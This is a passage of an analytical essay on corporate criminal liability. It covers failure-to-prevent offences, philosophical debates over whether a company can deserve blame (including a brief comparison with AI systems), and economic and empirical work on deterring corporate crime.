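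Park knew that the company had a rat problem and that his usual system for handling such problems had already failed at another warehouse. The doctrine is harder to defend when the defendant had no such warning, especially if the sentence is heavier than Park's $250 fine. Two executives of Quality Egg, an Iowa producer, were sentenced to three months in prison over a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, reasoning that the two men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation. They were not blameless, since there was considerable evidence of poor conditions on their farms, but prosecutors did not have to prove negligence to convict them.

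### The case for these offences

The main practical argument for these offences is that they put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, as Slabe notes. A company knows what training it gave, which warnings it received and why it approved an agent. A prosecutor has to reconstruct all this from outside, perhaps ten years later.

These offences also encourage boards to look for possible wrongdoing. Under the directing-mind test, directors protect the company by staying far away from anyone who might commit a crime. Under section 7, their ignorance is no defence, so the company has a reason to find out which of its agents are likely to pay bribes. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021), Lord Saville, who chaired a House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act, praised section 7 for putting the onus on companies to behave ethically. His committee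 had called the Act exemplary, according to UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 "an exemplary piece of legislation", say Lords Committee* (2019). However, the committee based that verdict largely on witnesses' opinions, at a time when only a handful of companies had been convicted under section 7.

The defence has the further advantage of separating companies that respondeat superior treats alike. With it, the American hotel company whose purchasing agent ignored two direct instructions could have asked a jury to consider whether its instructions, training and checks were good enough. It might still have lost, but the verdict would have depended on the quality of those precautions.

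### Objections and replies

The reversed burden of proof is the most serious difficulty. If jurors think a company's procedures are exactly as likely to have been reasonable as not, they must convict. A company can therefore be convicted even when there is reasonable doubt about whether it did anything wrong.

Defenders can point out that the prosecution must still prove the bribe or the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and that a company cannot go to prison. But the argument that the company holds the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The Law Commission's 2022 options paper distinguishes between a legal burden, which requires the defendant to prove its case, and an evidential burden, which requires only enough evidence to raise the issue, after which the prosecution must disprove it. John Park bore only the evidential burden. An evidential burden would force the company to produce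 its documents, and the prosecution could argue about what they show. A legal burden also gives the prosecution an advantage when the documents are inconclusive. That will produce more convictions, but each will be weaker evidence that the company was at fault.

Critics also worry about paper compliance, in which a company adopts policies and training to impress a court but carries on as before. HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* describes Ultra's policies as generic and says that employees ignored or easily got round the forms they were supposed to complete before bidding. The company's records wrongly classed some risky countries as low risk, so its Algerian agents escaped the closer checks they should have faced. Ultra accepted that its procedures were inadequate, and its efforts did not reduce its assessed culpability.

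This suggests that prosecutors can recognise empty procedures when they look closely. The Home Office also warns that a company can follow its guidance strictly and still fail the test if it has ignored risks specific to its business. That flexibility discourages box-ticking, but it leaves honest companies unsure how much they must do, with few contested trials to guide them.

The last objection is that these offences condemn a company that knew nothing. The name of the crime partly answers this, because a company convicted of failing to prevent bribery has not been convicted of bribery. The public can blame it for its poor controls without treating it as a briber. A commentary on Mondaq calls these strict liability offences, but Slabe's description of them as negligence offences with the burden of proof reversed is more accurate, because a company that proves it took reasonable care is acquitted.

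A company may also have changed by the time it is condemned. When Ultra settled, a private equity firm had bought it and all the managers and employees involved had left. The judge called it "effectively a different entity" from the one that committed the offences, and counted this as a reason to approve the agreement instead of insisting on a trial. The Serious Fraud Office does not intend to charge any individual over the bribery. Penalising the company under its new owners makes sense as a way to encourage buyers to check what they are buying, but much less sense as blame for the failures of people who had left.

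### The pump example and the missing offence

Section 199 does not make the pump company liable in the basic case. Fraud requires dishonesty, and the certifying officer honestly believed the certificate. There was no fraud to prevent, so the court would not consider the company's procedures. The same is true in variant (a), even though the company had no channel for defect reports and its procedures were terrible. Decree 231 and Article 102(2) have the same limit, and their lists of offences may not cover a patient's death.

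Parliament could extend the list, but even a general offence of failing to prevent crime, which the Law Commission opposed, would apply only if somebody had committed a crime. To cover the basic case, the offence would have to be based on the death itself. The prosecution would have to prove that the company's product killed someone, and the company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe proposes an offence of this type for AI developers.

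Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already comes close to an offence that starts from the harm. It requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks created by the business, so far as is reasonably practicable, and an accused employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A prosecutor could argue that certifying a pump for a particular room is part of how the company runs its business. The table compares section 199, assuming the company is large enough for it to apply, with an offence that starts from the harm.

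| Version of the case | Section 199: failure to prevent fraud | Offence based on the death, with a precautions defence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Not guilty | Guilty unless the company proves reasonable precautions |
| (a) No channel for defect reports | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| (b) Managers kept the teams apart | Guilty if a manager committed fraud and the company cannot prove its defence | Almost certainly guilty |
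| Officer knew the certificate was false | Guilty unless the company proves reasonable fraud procedures | Guilty unless the company proves reasonable precautions |

In the last row, a company with an excellent system could now be acquitted, whereas under respondeat superior it could not. In variant (b), a manager who suspected that the certificate was false and let the officer sign it to secure a sale may well have committed fraud, but one who only wanted to keep bad news from the sales staff probably did not.

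For variant (a), the law could instead use an offence modelled on the American crime that TD Bank admitted. It could require every maker of medical devices to run a system for reporting defects, and punish a wilful failure to do so whether or not anyone died. But if each manager honestly assumed that someone else was responsible for the reporting channel, the failure was careless, not wilful. The offence based on the death avoids that problem, but it makes the company prove its own innocence. In the basic case, the verdict would probably depend on whether a reasonable certification procedure would have made the officer ask how cold the room was.

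## Whether a group can deserve blame that no member deserves

Laws based on organisational fault assume that a company can itself be at fault, but philosophers disagree about whether it can. Individualists think that only human beings can deserve blame, so if everyone in a company is innocent, nobody is to blame. Collectivists think that some groups can deserve blame beyond what their members deserve, and occasionally when no member deserves any.

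*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) defends collectivism but rejects the quickest argument for it. Our dislike of the idea that a terrible harm was nobody's fault doesn't show that a company was at fault. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures people in a town centre, and the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly, nobody is to blame. An individualist can say the same about some accidents at work. Collectivists therefore need to show that a company is the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

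### French's argument from the decision structure

The philosopher Peter French made the best-known early attempt, in 1979, to show that a corporation can act intentionally. Fourie (2026) summarises his argument in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. A corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions. When people act within this structure, it combines their separate acts and intentions into one decision, and we can then describe what happened as something the corporation did intentionally.

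Suppose the directors of a shipping line vote to close a route. One wants to please the chair, another has a grudge against the route's manager, and a third has misread the accounts. The company's rules allow a route to be closed by a majority vote on a proposal from the finance department, and the department proposed this closure because the route was losing money. We could describe the vote as several people acting for private reasons, but it also makes sense to say that the company closed the route because the route was losing money, even if no director voted for that reason.

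French's account explains how an act can belong to a company. It also excludes some acts, such as a clerk stealing from the till, because they don't carry out a company decision. The account works less well where people ignore the official organization chart, as they often do. It also doesn't establish that a group capable of making decisions can deserve blame, since a chess club can decide to meet on Tuesdays without being a moral agent.

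### The discursive dilemma

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a different argument, which starts from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a toy company's safety committee must release a toy if its paint is safe and its parts are too big to swallow, and hold it back otherwise. The three members vote as follows.

| | Is the paint safe? | Are the parts too big to swallow? | Release the toy? |
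|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent, because a toy that passes both tests should be released. The committee could vote only on whether to release the toy, but then its decision would not follow from its own findings. Or it could vote on the two tests and accept whatever follows, which List calls the premise-based procedure. It would then release a toy that two of its three members want to hold back.

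List explains that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on each of several connected questions and remain consistent, so it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. This is a good answer to people who think "the company believes" just means that most people in the company believe it.

List also argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals, and that this gives us some reason to think they really are agents. He accepts that these explanations are simplified and that the reason is provisional. The voting argument seems stronger because it does not depend on how economists describe firms.

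In the table, member A wanted to release the toy and could take the blame if it hurt a child. But suppose there is a third test, such as whether the battery stays cool, and each member thinks the toy fails a different test. The toy passes each test by two votes to one, so the committee releases a toy that all three members think is unsafe. Pettit argues that in cases like this the group can be responsible even though no individual is.

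### When voting rules leave nobody responsible

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees call a responsibility gap a "responsibility void" when it results from several people's combined actions. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, they helped to cause the outcome, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

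In one example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to agree where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither had a better choice that day, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet. You could still blame them for not agreeing on a place earlier, and this reasoning is also relevant to companies that never arranged for their staff to share information.

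The toy committee does not produce a void on this account, at least if its members may vote against their real opinions. Braham and van Hees argued in 2011 that each member of such a committee could vote no on every test (described in Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021, *The problem of no hands*). Any one member of the toy committee could have stopped the release by changing a single yes to a no. Nobody did, so all three are responsible.

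It is not obvious that people should vote this way. If a company asks a chemist whether a toy's paint is toxic, the chemist should not lie about the paint because of worries about the battery. But the chemist could share those worries with the others. Once the three compared their answers, they would see that they all thought the toy was unsafe, and if they released it without objecting, all three would deserve some blame. The dilemma shows that a group's decision can differ from what its members think, but it is much weaker evidence that a group can be to blame when its members are not.

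Duijf and Van De Putte then proved that when members may vote however they like, a monotonic rule produces no voids. For the toy committee, a rule is monotonic if passing an extra test can never count against release. This is because the best way for a member to prevent release is to vote no on everything, and if every member did that, the committee would not release the toy. So if the committee does release it, at least one member must have voted yes where a no would have made release less likely.

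Other rules can produce voids. Suppose the committee had an absurd rule to release any toy that passes an odd number of the three tests. A member who wants to prevent the release, but doesn't know how the others will vote, does best to vote yes on either two tests or none. If each member votes yes on a different pair, every test passes by two votes to one. The toy has then passed three tests, an odd number, so the committee releases it, although no member could have chosen a better vote in advance.

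No sensible company would adopt that rule, but something similar could happen by accident. Suppose a gauge reads two degrees too low, and the hardware and software teams each add a two-degree correction without knowing about the other. Either correction alone would have fixed the gauge, but together they make it read two degrees too high.

Braham and van Hees also show that, unless one person can force any outcome, a procedure can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment. Different people may then be responsible for different features of the same outcome.

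They illustrate this with an economics department that has to choose between Ben and Alice, who study voting theory, and Charlie, a statistical economist. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a voting theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for both. After a fatal accident, an inquiry might similarly find one person responsible for a design and another for a sale, which may not satisfy the victim's family.

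### Whether a company is fit to be held responsible

Even if groups can make decisions of their own, they may not be able to deserve blame for them. Pettit set out conditions for being "fit to be held responsible", which List adapts as follows:

1. **Moral agency.** The agent can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgements.
2. **Relevant information.** It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or at least reasonable access to it.
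3. **Free choice.** It has enough freedom and control over what it does.

A company can meet the first condition if it has suitable procedures, such as a safety committee with the power to stop a product. List stresses that this depends on how the company is organised, so not every company qualifies. The third condition is more controversial, but companies often have real alternatives. If a board considers a safer plan and rejects it, the company could have acted differently, and its decision made the difference to what happened.

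A large company can usually collect more information than any one person, so it seems to meet the second condition easily. The pump company did not combine what its engineer and its salesperson knew, but perhaps it had reasonable access to both facts. The basic case could go either way. In variant (a), where the company had no channel for defect reports, it is harder to say that it had access. This has the awkward result that a company meets the conditions for blame less clearly the worse it is organised.

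List discusses this problem using the English ferry disaster of 1987. He thinks nobody should have allowed the ferry company to run ferries if it did not meet the conditions. He suggests requiring powerful organisations in dangerous industries to prove that they meet the conditions before they are licensed. This is a sensible way to prevent future gaps, but it does not help us decide whom to blame after a ferry has capsized.

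A better answer is that negligent ignorance is no excuse for companies either, as Thompson says of officials. If the pump company should have seen that it needed a reporting channel, we can blame it for the ignorance that resulted from not having one, but only for carelessness.

### Velasquez on who originates an act

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez is probably the best-known critic of corporate blame. He argues that only those who originate an act can deserve blame for it, and that a company's acts always originate in its members. As Fourie explains, Velasquez accepts that a company shapes its members' intentions, but he thinks the company merely carries them out. He later added that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions, while companies have them only in an "as-if" sense.

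List rejects the second premise by comparing a company to a human body. A person's brain and muscles produce everything the person does, but we hold the person responsible, not the muscles. Unlike muscles, however, employees can refuse to take part. List replies that even if an artificial agent replaced someone's cerebellum, the whole person would still be the one who acted. This reply is less convincing, because many people would also blame the artificial part if it could understand what it was doing and refuse to do it. Still, the comparison shows that an act can belong to a whole even though its parts carried it out. List does not deny that employees can also be to blame for carrying out, authorising or designing what the company does.

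Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that a company is not to blame even when some of its members are guilty. They reason that the company could only do what those members made it do, like a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered, and so has an excuse. But many companies are less helpless than that, because they can adopt procedures designed to block what a dishonest member wants, such as requiring two signatures on a payment or letting auditors stop a deal.

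Now suppose that no member is guilty. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that even if a company can have intentions, this does not make it responsible for a particular harm. They imagine a mafia boss who plans to kill a rival, but before he can, his toddler shoots the rival with a real gun, thinking it is a toy. The boss wanted the rival dead but did not murder him. Similarly, a company might have bad intentions that played no part in the harm its employees caused. They say that theories such as Pettit's describe only "a corporation in a vat", which has attitudes but no clear connection to events.

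This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to blame the pump company in the basic case. The company did not intend to certify an unsafe pump and had no policy of hiding defects, so there is no bad intention to connect to the death. In variant (b), however, the certifying officer did not know about the fault because the managers had kept the teams apart. If keeping them apart was company policy, French's theory can connect the company's intention to the death.

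Bhargava and Velasquez also object that these theories cannot account for excuses. They think their opponents cannot explain why BP would not be to blame if a foreign government had planted an agent in the company to cause an oil spill. French can easily explain this, since BP did not decide on the sabotage through its own procedures. They then ask for an example of a group that has an excuse for a decision its members did not individually share. The toy committee could be one. Suppose a supplier forged the paint tests, and the committee released a toy even though each member had a different reason for wanting to hold it back. If the paint then poisoned a child, the committee could fairly reply that the supplier had deceived it.

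### Guilt and group emotions

Another objection is that blame is meant to be felt, and companies feel nothing. List agrees that companies are not conscious, because they lack the dense internal feedback that seems to accompany consciousness in human brains. He concludes that they have no moral rights for their own sake, only rights that serve the interests of people and perhaps animals. But he thinks they can still be responsible, since his three conditions for responsibility don't include having feelings.

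Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, takes the bolder view that corporations do have emotions. These are group-level states that draw on members' emotions, although a corporation has a narrower range than a person. After a fatal accident, for example, the staff might feel ashamed, the chair might apologise, and the company might withdraw the product. We could describe all this as the company feeling guilty.

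But in that example, only the people feel anything. If the staff did nothing wrong, they probably feel something closer to regret than to guilt, and it is hard to see how their regret could add up to guilt on the company's part. So group emotions help least in the case at issue here, where every member is innocent. Rich seems to give a better reply in questioning whether moral judgement depends on emotion at all. Courts convict people who feel no remorse, provided they knew what they were doing and could have acted differently. Blaming a company would then mean judging that it acted wrongly and demanding that it change. This is still blame, though it lacks much of what makes blame unpleasant for a person.

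### Innocent shareholders and staff

Punishing a company also hurts people who did nothing wrong. The philosopher John Hasnas accepts that the threat of punishment can push managers to prevent crimes, but he still considers punishing companies unjust collective punishment. If a company is fined for its directors' fraud, cleaners who had no part in it could lose their jobs. This objection applies to punishment rather than blame, because a company could deserve condemnation even if every way of punishing it were unfair.

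One reply is that ordinary punishment hurts innocent people too. When a court sends a parent to prison, the children suffer, though the court is not punishing them. The comparison works reasonably well when the company's guilty managers lose money or their jobs, but badly when nobody in the company is guilty, because the guilty parent at least serves the sentence, whereas innocent people bear the whole cost of the company's fine.

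Shareholders have a weaker complaint than employees. They chose to invest, they share in any profits, and the law usually limits their losses to what they put in. Employees usually haven't agreed to such a bargain. But a shareholder who sold before the scandal keeps the profits, while the buyer pays for the fine. List mentions restrictions on a company's operations as an alternative to fines, but these can lead to job losses too.

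Velasquez also worries that if we punish companies, the individuals who did wrong may escape. Pettit has the opposite worry, that if we never hold companies responsible, people will use them to do harm in ways that leave no individual fully to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who sets up an organisation for that purpose is guilty of doing so. This reply covers the managers who separated the teams in variant (b), but not later managers who inherited the arrangement without knowing why it existed.

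### Group agents and AI systems

In 2021, List compared group agents with artificial intelligence. Fourie reports that on List's view, an agent needs some representation of how things are, some goals, and the ability to act on both. Its "hardware" can be biological, social or electronic. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet these requirements. Deserving blame is much harder, because it requires the three conditions above, but he sees no reason in principle why a future robot could not meet them.

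Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2013 that because criminal law already applies to corporations, which are abstract, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. Bhargava and Velasquez think this comparison fails because companies consist of people and act through them, and AI systems do not.

They point out that most of the moral arguments about corporate blame depend on the people in the company. Punishing a company might encourage its shareholders to supervise the managers, or it might harm innocent staff, but an AI system has no shareholders or staff. In their example, a racist organisation would change if everyone in it gave up their racist beliefs, but a loan-approval system built by a racist programmer would carry on as before even if the programmer gave up theirs. They also doubt that punishing a self-driving car would mean anything, and say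 that infecting it with a virus would be about as useful as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

This is a good reply to Hallevy but a weaker one to List, who tests companies and AI systems separately against the same conditions. Bhargava and Velasquez themselves suggest that arguing directly about whether AI systems are responsible may be easier than starting from companies. Their claim that AI systems are not made up of agents also needs qualifying, because some systems now consist of several AI agents working together, though those agents are still not people with jobs or savings to lose.

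Fourie would separate whether an AI system is a moral agent from whether the law should treat it as a legal agent. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that companies may be a sufficient precedent for giving robots legal personhood. A legislature could therefore let people sue an AI system in its own name, as they can sue a company, without deciding whether the system could ever deserve blame.

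## How liability is meant to change a company's conduct

Someone who thinks a company can never deserve blame may still want courts to fine it, usually because a penalty gives its owners and managers an incentive to prevent harm. This reasoning applies whether or not a company has a mind, because it depends only on the people who run the company responding to costs.

### Becker's rule

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. In its simplest form, his rule is that a penalty deters an offence when the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it exceeds the gain. Suppose a factory saves £10,000 by dumping a load of waste, and the authorities catch one dumper in twenty. A fine of £100,000 adds only £5,000 to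 the expected cost of dumping, so the fine must exceed £200,000 to deter the factory.

This version leaves out attitudes to risk. People who dislike risk will fear a small chance of a huge fine more than a large chance of a modest one, even if the average fine is the same. But Becker noted that judges tend to believe certainty of punishment deters offenders more than severity does, which on his theory would mean that offenders enjoy risk.

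He did not think the state should try to prevent every offence. Police, courts and prisons cost money, and at some point extra enforcement costs more than the harm it prevents. Fines are cheap by comparison, since they mostly move money from one party to another.

The rule can apply even to harm that nobody intended. Nobody at the pump company weighed a gain against a penalty before the officer signed the certificate, but someone did decide, or failed to consider, how much to spend on testing pumps and passing on defect reports. The prospect of a fine can influence that.

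### Why fine the company as well as the culprit

Arlen and Kraakman (1997) begin *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* with a slogan they compare to a bumper sticker, "corporations don't misbehave, people do". The law could usually rely on punishing employees if they could pay for all the harm they caused and always weighed the consequences sensibly. But few employees could pay a fine large enough to make up for a low chance of detection. Prison is expensive, and a long sentence for a minor offence would be unjust. The company can also often find and discipline the culprit more cheaply than the state can.

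In a footnote to their article, they say that company liability might be justified even if every employee were rich and rational, if no individual could be held personally responsible for an accident. But they suspect that many such accidents could be traced to managers.

Liability also affects how much a company produces. If a manufacturer has to pay for the injuries its pumps cause, it must charge more for the pumps, and some hospitals will buy a safer model instead. And liability influences decisions that outsiders cannot easily regulate. A court would struggle to say which bonus schemes tempt sales staff to lie, but a company that must pay damages for those lies has a reason to find out.

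### When monitoring makes a company worse off

Respondeat superior makes a company liable for offences its employees commit in the course of their work. Arlen and Kraakman class it as strict liability because the company is liable however careful it was, although prosecutors may still have to prove that the employee had a guilty mind. This gives companies good reason to take measures that only make offences harder to commit, such as locking a drugs cabinet, but it can discourage monitoring, which also makes offences easier to discover and so can expose the company to more liability.

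The table gives an example. The expected total is the number of offences multiplied by the chance of detection and the fine.

| Company's choice | Offences | Chance of detection | Fine per detected offence | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Monitoring, same fine | 6 | 20% | 100 | 120 |
| Monitoring, reduced fine | 6 | 20% | 50 | 60 |

With a fixed fine of 100, monitoring prevents four offences but raises the company's expected fines by 20, before counting the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine to 1,000 doesn't help, because the company would then expect to pay 1,000 without monitoring and 1,200 with it. In Arlen and Kraakman's own example, monitoring cuts offences from five to three but raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, so expected fines rise by half.

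Monitoring does not always backfire like this. If it cut offences from ten to four, expected fines would fall from 100 to 80. But the company would save only 20 by preventing six offences, so it would probably still monitor too little.

Halving the fine for companies that monitor solves the problem in the table. Monitoring then reduces a company's expected fines from 100 to 60, so the company saves money if monitoring costs less than 40. If each offence does harm worth 10, preventing four offences also saves other people 40, so the company has a reason to monitor exactly when the benefit to everyone exceeds the cost. Both fines also equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so the company pays, on average, for the harm it does.

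The law could go further and excuse companies that monitor properly. They would have a strong reason to monitor but would pay nothing for the six remaining offences, so a harmful business could grow larger than it should. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a "composite" rule, with a high penalty for companies that neglect their duties and a lower but still substantial one for those that meet them. The weakness of this rule is that courts must decide what counts as good monitoring, and if they set the standard too low, companies will monitor too little.

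Reducing the penalty for a company that monitors its staff and reports misconduct also makes its warnings to them more believable. A broker may know that the firm records phone calls but doubt that anyone listens to them, or that the firm would report what it heard. If the firm would lose the reduction by ignoring the recordings, the broker has more reason to believe the warning.

The pump company in variant (a) might face the same problem in deciding whether to build a channel for defect reports. The channel would prevent some failures, but it would also create documents that prosecutors could use. If hospitals would otherwise attribute a death to the patient's illness, the company might be financially safer without the channel. If investigators would examine the pump after any death, the channel would barely increase the chance of detection, and a fixed fine would encourage the company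 to build it.

### How American practice rewards precautions

Respondeat superior provides no such reduction, as the Hilton case showed. American practice makes up for this when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and when judges set the fine.

The federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which date from 1991, give a company credit for an effective compliance programme. A company starts with a culpability score of five, and the programme takes off three points, which lowers the recommended fine range by 60 per cent. Arlen and Kraakman classed the guidelines as a composite rule but thought they still gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report.

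Prosecutors can offer more than judges can. Besides deferred prosecution agreements, like the one Ultra Electronics made in Britain, they can offer a non-prosecution agreement, under which they file no charges if the company keeps its promises. They can also issue a declination, a decision not to prosecute. Some agreements require a monitor, an outsider who checks the company's reforms at the company's expense. In December 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would use monitors only when the benefits justified them and would cap their fees, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Deputy Attorney General's Keynote Address at ACI Conference* (2025).

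On 10 March 2026 the department issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal cases except antitrust. It has three tiers:

1. **Declination.** A company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right in good time faces no penalty and no monitor. Davis Polk's *DOJ Announces Self-Disclosure Policy All Criminal Cases* explains that prosecutors may refuse if there are aggravating circumstances, such as pervasive misconduct or repeat offending.
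2. **Near miss.** A company that cooperates and puts things right, but whose report doesn't count as voluntary or whose case is too serious for a declination, will usually receive a non-prosecution agreement. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the terms as less than three years, no monitor and a penalty reduction of 50 to 75 per cent.
3. **Other cases.** Companies that meet neither set of conditions have no assurance of such lenient terms.

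Becker's rule helps show how much a company's decision to report depends on the first tier. Suppose a company discovers an offence that carries a fine of 100, and the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of finding out. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of 10. Reporting costs nothing if the company gets a declination, but between 25 and 50 if the case is a near miss. Looking only at fines, the company should report if it is more than 80 per cent sure of a declination, or more than 60 per cent sure if it can count on the largest discount. Being that sure is hard, because prosecutors have discretion over serious cases and the department treats such policies as internal guidance that gives companies no rights.

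Whistleblowers can change this calculation by raising the chance of discovery. Davis Polk (2025) reports that the department's whistleblower programme had received more than 1,100 submissions by December 2025. If the chance of discovery rose to 60 per cent, even the worst near-miss outcome would cost the company less than keeping quiet.

The policy is more generous than Arlen and Kraakman recommended, because a company that receives a declination pays no penalty for the offences it failed to prevent, although it may have to give up its profits from them and compensate victims. Coffee (2022) complains that American enforcement has become "more carrots than sticks" and criticises sentencing credit for compliance plans that have failed. His general complaint is fair, but an offence does not prove that a plan was worthless. In the table, monitoring prevents four offences out of ten, and a company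 caught over one of the other six may still have monitored well.

### Whether civil liability could do the same work

A penalty does not have to be criminal to change a company's conduct. Vikramaditya Khanna, a law professor, asked in 1996 what purpose corporate criminal liability serves and answered "almost none". In *What Rises from the Ashes?*, Khanna (2022) again argues that a company cannot go to prison, and that a civil court could impose the same fine or take away the same licence. Civil agencies can also demand documents and testimony, often more easily than prosecutors can. Proof beyond reasonable doubt protects people from wrongful imprisonment, so Khanna sees little reason to give companies the same protection.

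He attributes the survival of corporate criminal liability largely to its history. In seventeenth-century England, courts convicted towns of public nuisance for letting their roads and bridges fall into disrepair. Often nobody could show which individual had failed to do the repairs. Government agencies had few civil powers until the twentieth century, so criminal law filled the gap. These early cases look rather like the pump example, but the courts wanted the bridges mended and had little interest in whether a town had a guilty mind.

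Some argue that companies fear a criminal conviction more than a civil judgment for the same amount, because a conviction carries a stigma. Khanna doubts this. He says customers may leave a company that cheated them whether the case is criminal or civil, but have less reason to leave one whose pollution harmed other people. He also says that after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, people remembered the $5 billion in punitive damages better than the $125 million criminal settlement, though courts later cut the damages heavily. Other critics add that a strong stigma could push companies to spend more on monitoring than the harm justifies.

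Friedman (2000), in *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability*, concedes that civil liability may deter more cheaply, but argues that only a criminal conviction expresses the community's condemnation. In his view, companies that faced only civil penalties could pay to avoid the condemnation a person would receive for the same conduct, and everyone would come to see the payment as a cost of doing business. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, connect condemnation with deterrence by arguing that corporate liability helps to set ethical norms, which discourage employees from taking part in misconduct.

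Friedman's argument is good when the company is at fault. But he says the condemnation lies mainly in the guilty verdict. Declinations and deferred prosecution agreements avoid that verdict, so a system that settles most of its large cases this way gives up much of what he values and begins to resemble the civil system Khanna prefers. His argument also doesn't support convicting the pump company in the basic case, where everyone took ordinary care. A civil penalty could give the company the same reason to improve its procedures without condemning it for what may have been bad luck. In variant (b), where managers kept the teams apart on purpose, the public has good reason to condemn the company, and a civil penalty alone would not do that.

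### Companies that cannot pay and companies too important to convict

Fines deter less than intended when they exceed what a company can pay. Suppose an offence does £10 million of harm and has a 5 per cent chance of detection. The fine would have to be £200 million for the expected penalty to equal the harm, but a company worth £30 million can lose only £30 million, so its expected penalty is £1.5 million. Raising the fine further makes no difference to the owners, though staff may lose their jobs as a result.

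The state could respond by punishing managers personally or by inspecting more often, since a smaller fine is enough when detection is likely. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a rule excusing companies that take the required precautions can also work better here. Under that rule, the penalty a company expects for neglecting the precautions only has to exceed what they cost, and doesn't have to be as large as the harm.

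A very large company may be able to pay any likely fine, but prosecutors may be afraid to seek a conviction because the company could lose its licence or its government contracts, and customers and other firms could be harmed too. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after a jury convicted it in 2002 over the destruction of documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. In 2012 the bank HSBC avoided prosecution for failures in its money-laundering controls by agreeing to pay about $1.9 billion. *Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by the Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee, found that senior officials had rejected an internal recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system.

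In Becker's terms, a penalty that prosecutors are afraid to use has a probability close to zero, so its size hardly matters. Prosecutors can use deferred prosecution agreements instead, but a bank that knows it is too important to convict can bargain for a better agreement. The threat of conviction would be more credible if conviction were separated from its most destructive consequences, so that a regulator could decide whether the company should keep its licence. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and stayed in business, which suggests that this can work.

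## What the evidence shows about deterrence

Becker's model predicts that companies will offend less when penalties become larger or more likely. Researchers have tested this with data on inspections, settlements, share prices and repeat offending. There is good evidence that safety regulators can reduce harm, but the evidence that criminal punishment changes how companies behave is weaker and sometimes contradictory.

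### Reviews of the research

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 studies that met their criteria. Some were experiments or surveys about how people would behave in an imagined situation, and others used records of what companies had done. The reviewers calculated the average effect of each type of intervention on offending.

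The table shows their results from studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending. Some studies reported a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Others reported the difference between two groups of companies in standard deviations, so numbers can't be compared across columns. "Significant" means chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

| Approach | Correlation | Difference between groups |
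|---|---|---|
| Laws alone | Too few studies | 0.02, borderline (5 results) |
| Punishment | 0.08, not significant (10 results) | 0.20, not significant (5 results) |
| Regulation, including inspections | −0.06, not significant (18 results) | 0.87, significant (8 results) |
| Several approaches together | 0.11, significant (6 results) | Too few studies |

Punishment had no significant effect on companies, individuals or geographic areas, but this doesn't rule out a deterrent effect. For the five group comparisons, the plausible values ran from −1.10 to 1.50, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The ten correlations are more informative because their plausible range, −0.02 to 0.18, allows for a modest deterrent effect but not a strong one.

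The results for regulation conflict. An effect of 0.87 is large by the usual conventions, but the 18 correlations average roughly zero. Simpson and colleagues speculate that beyond a certain point regulation makes companies defiant. A simpler explanation is that agencies often inspect the worst companies most, so more inspections would go with more offending even if each inspection reduced it.

Combining several approaches had a small but consistent effect on both individuals and companies. However, all these studies compared people or companies at one point in time, and the category covers so many combinations that a government can't use the result to choose one.

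Weaker studies, those without an experimental design or statistical controls for other differences between companies, were more likely to find that an intervention worked. Of the 25 averages the reviewers calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

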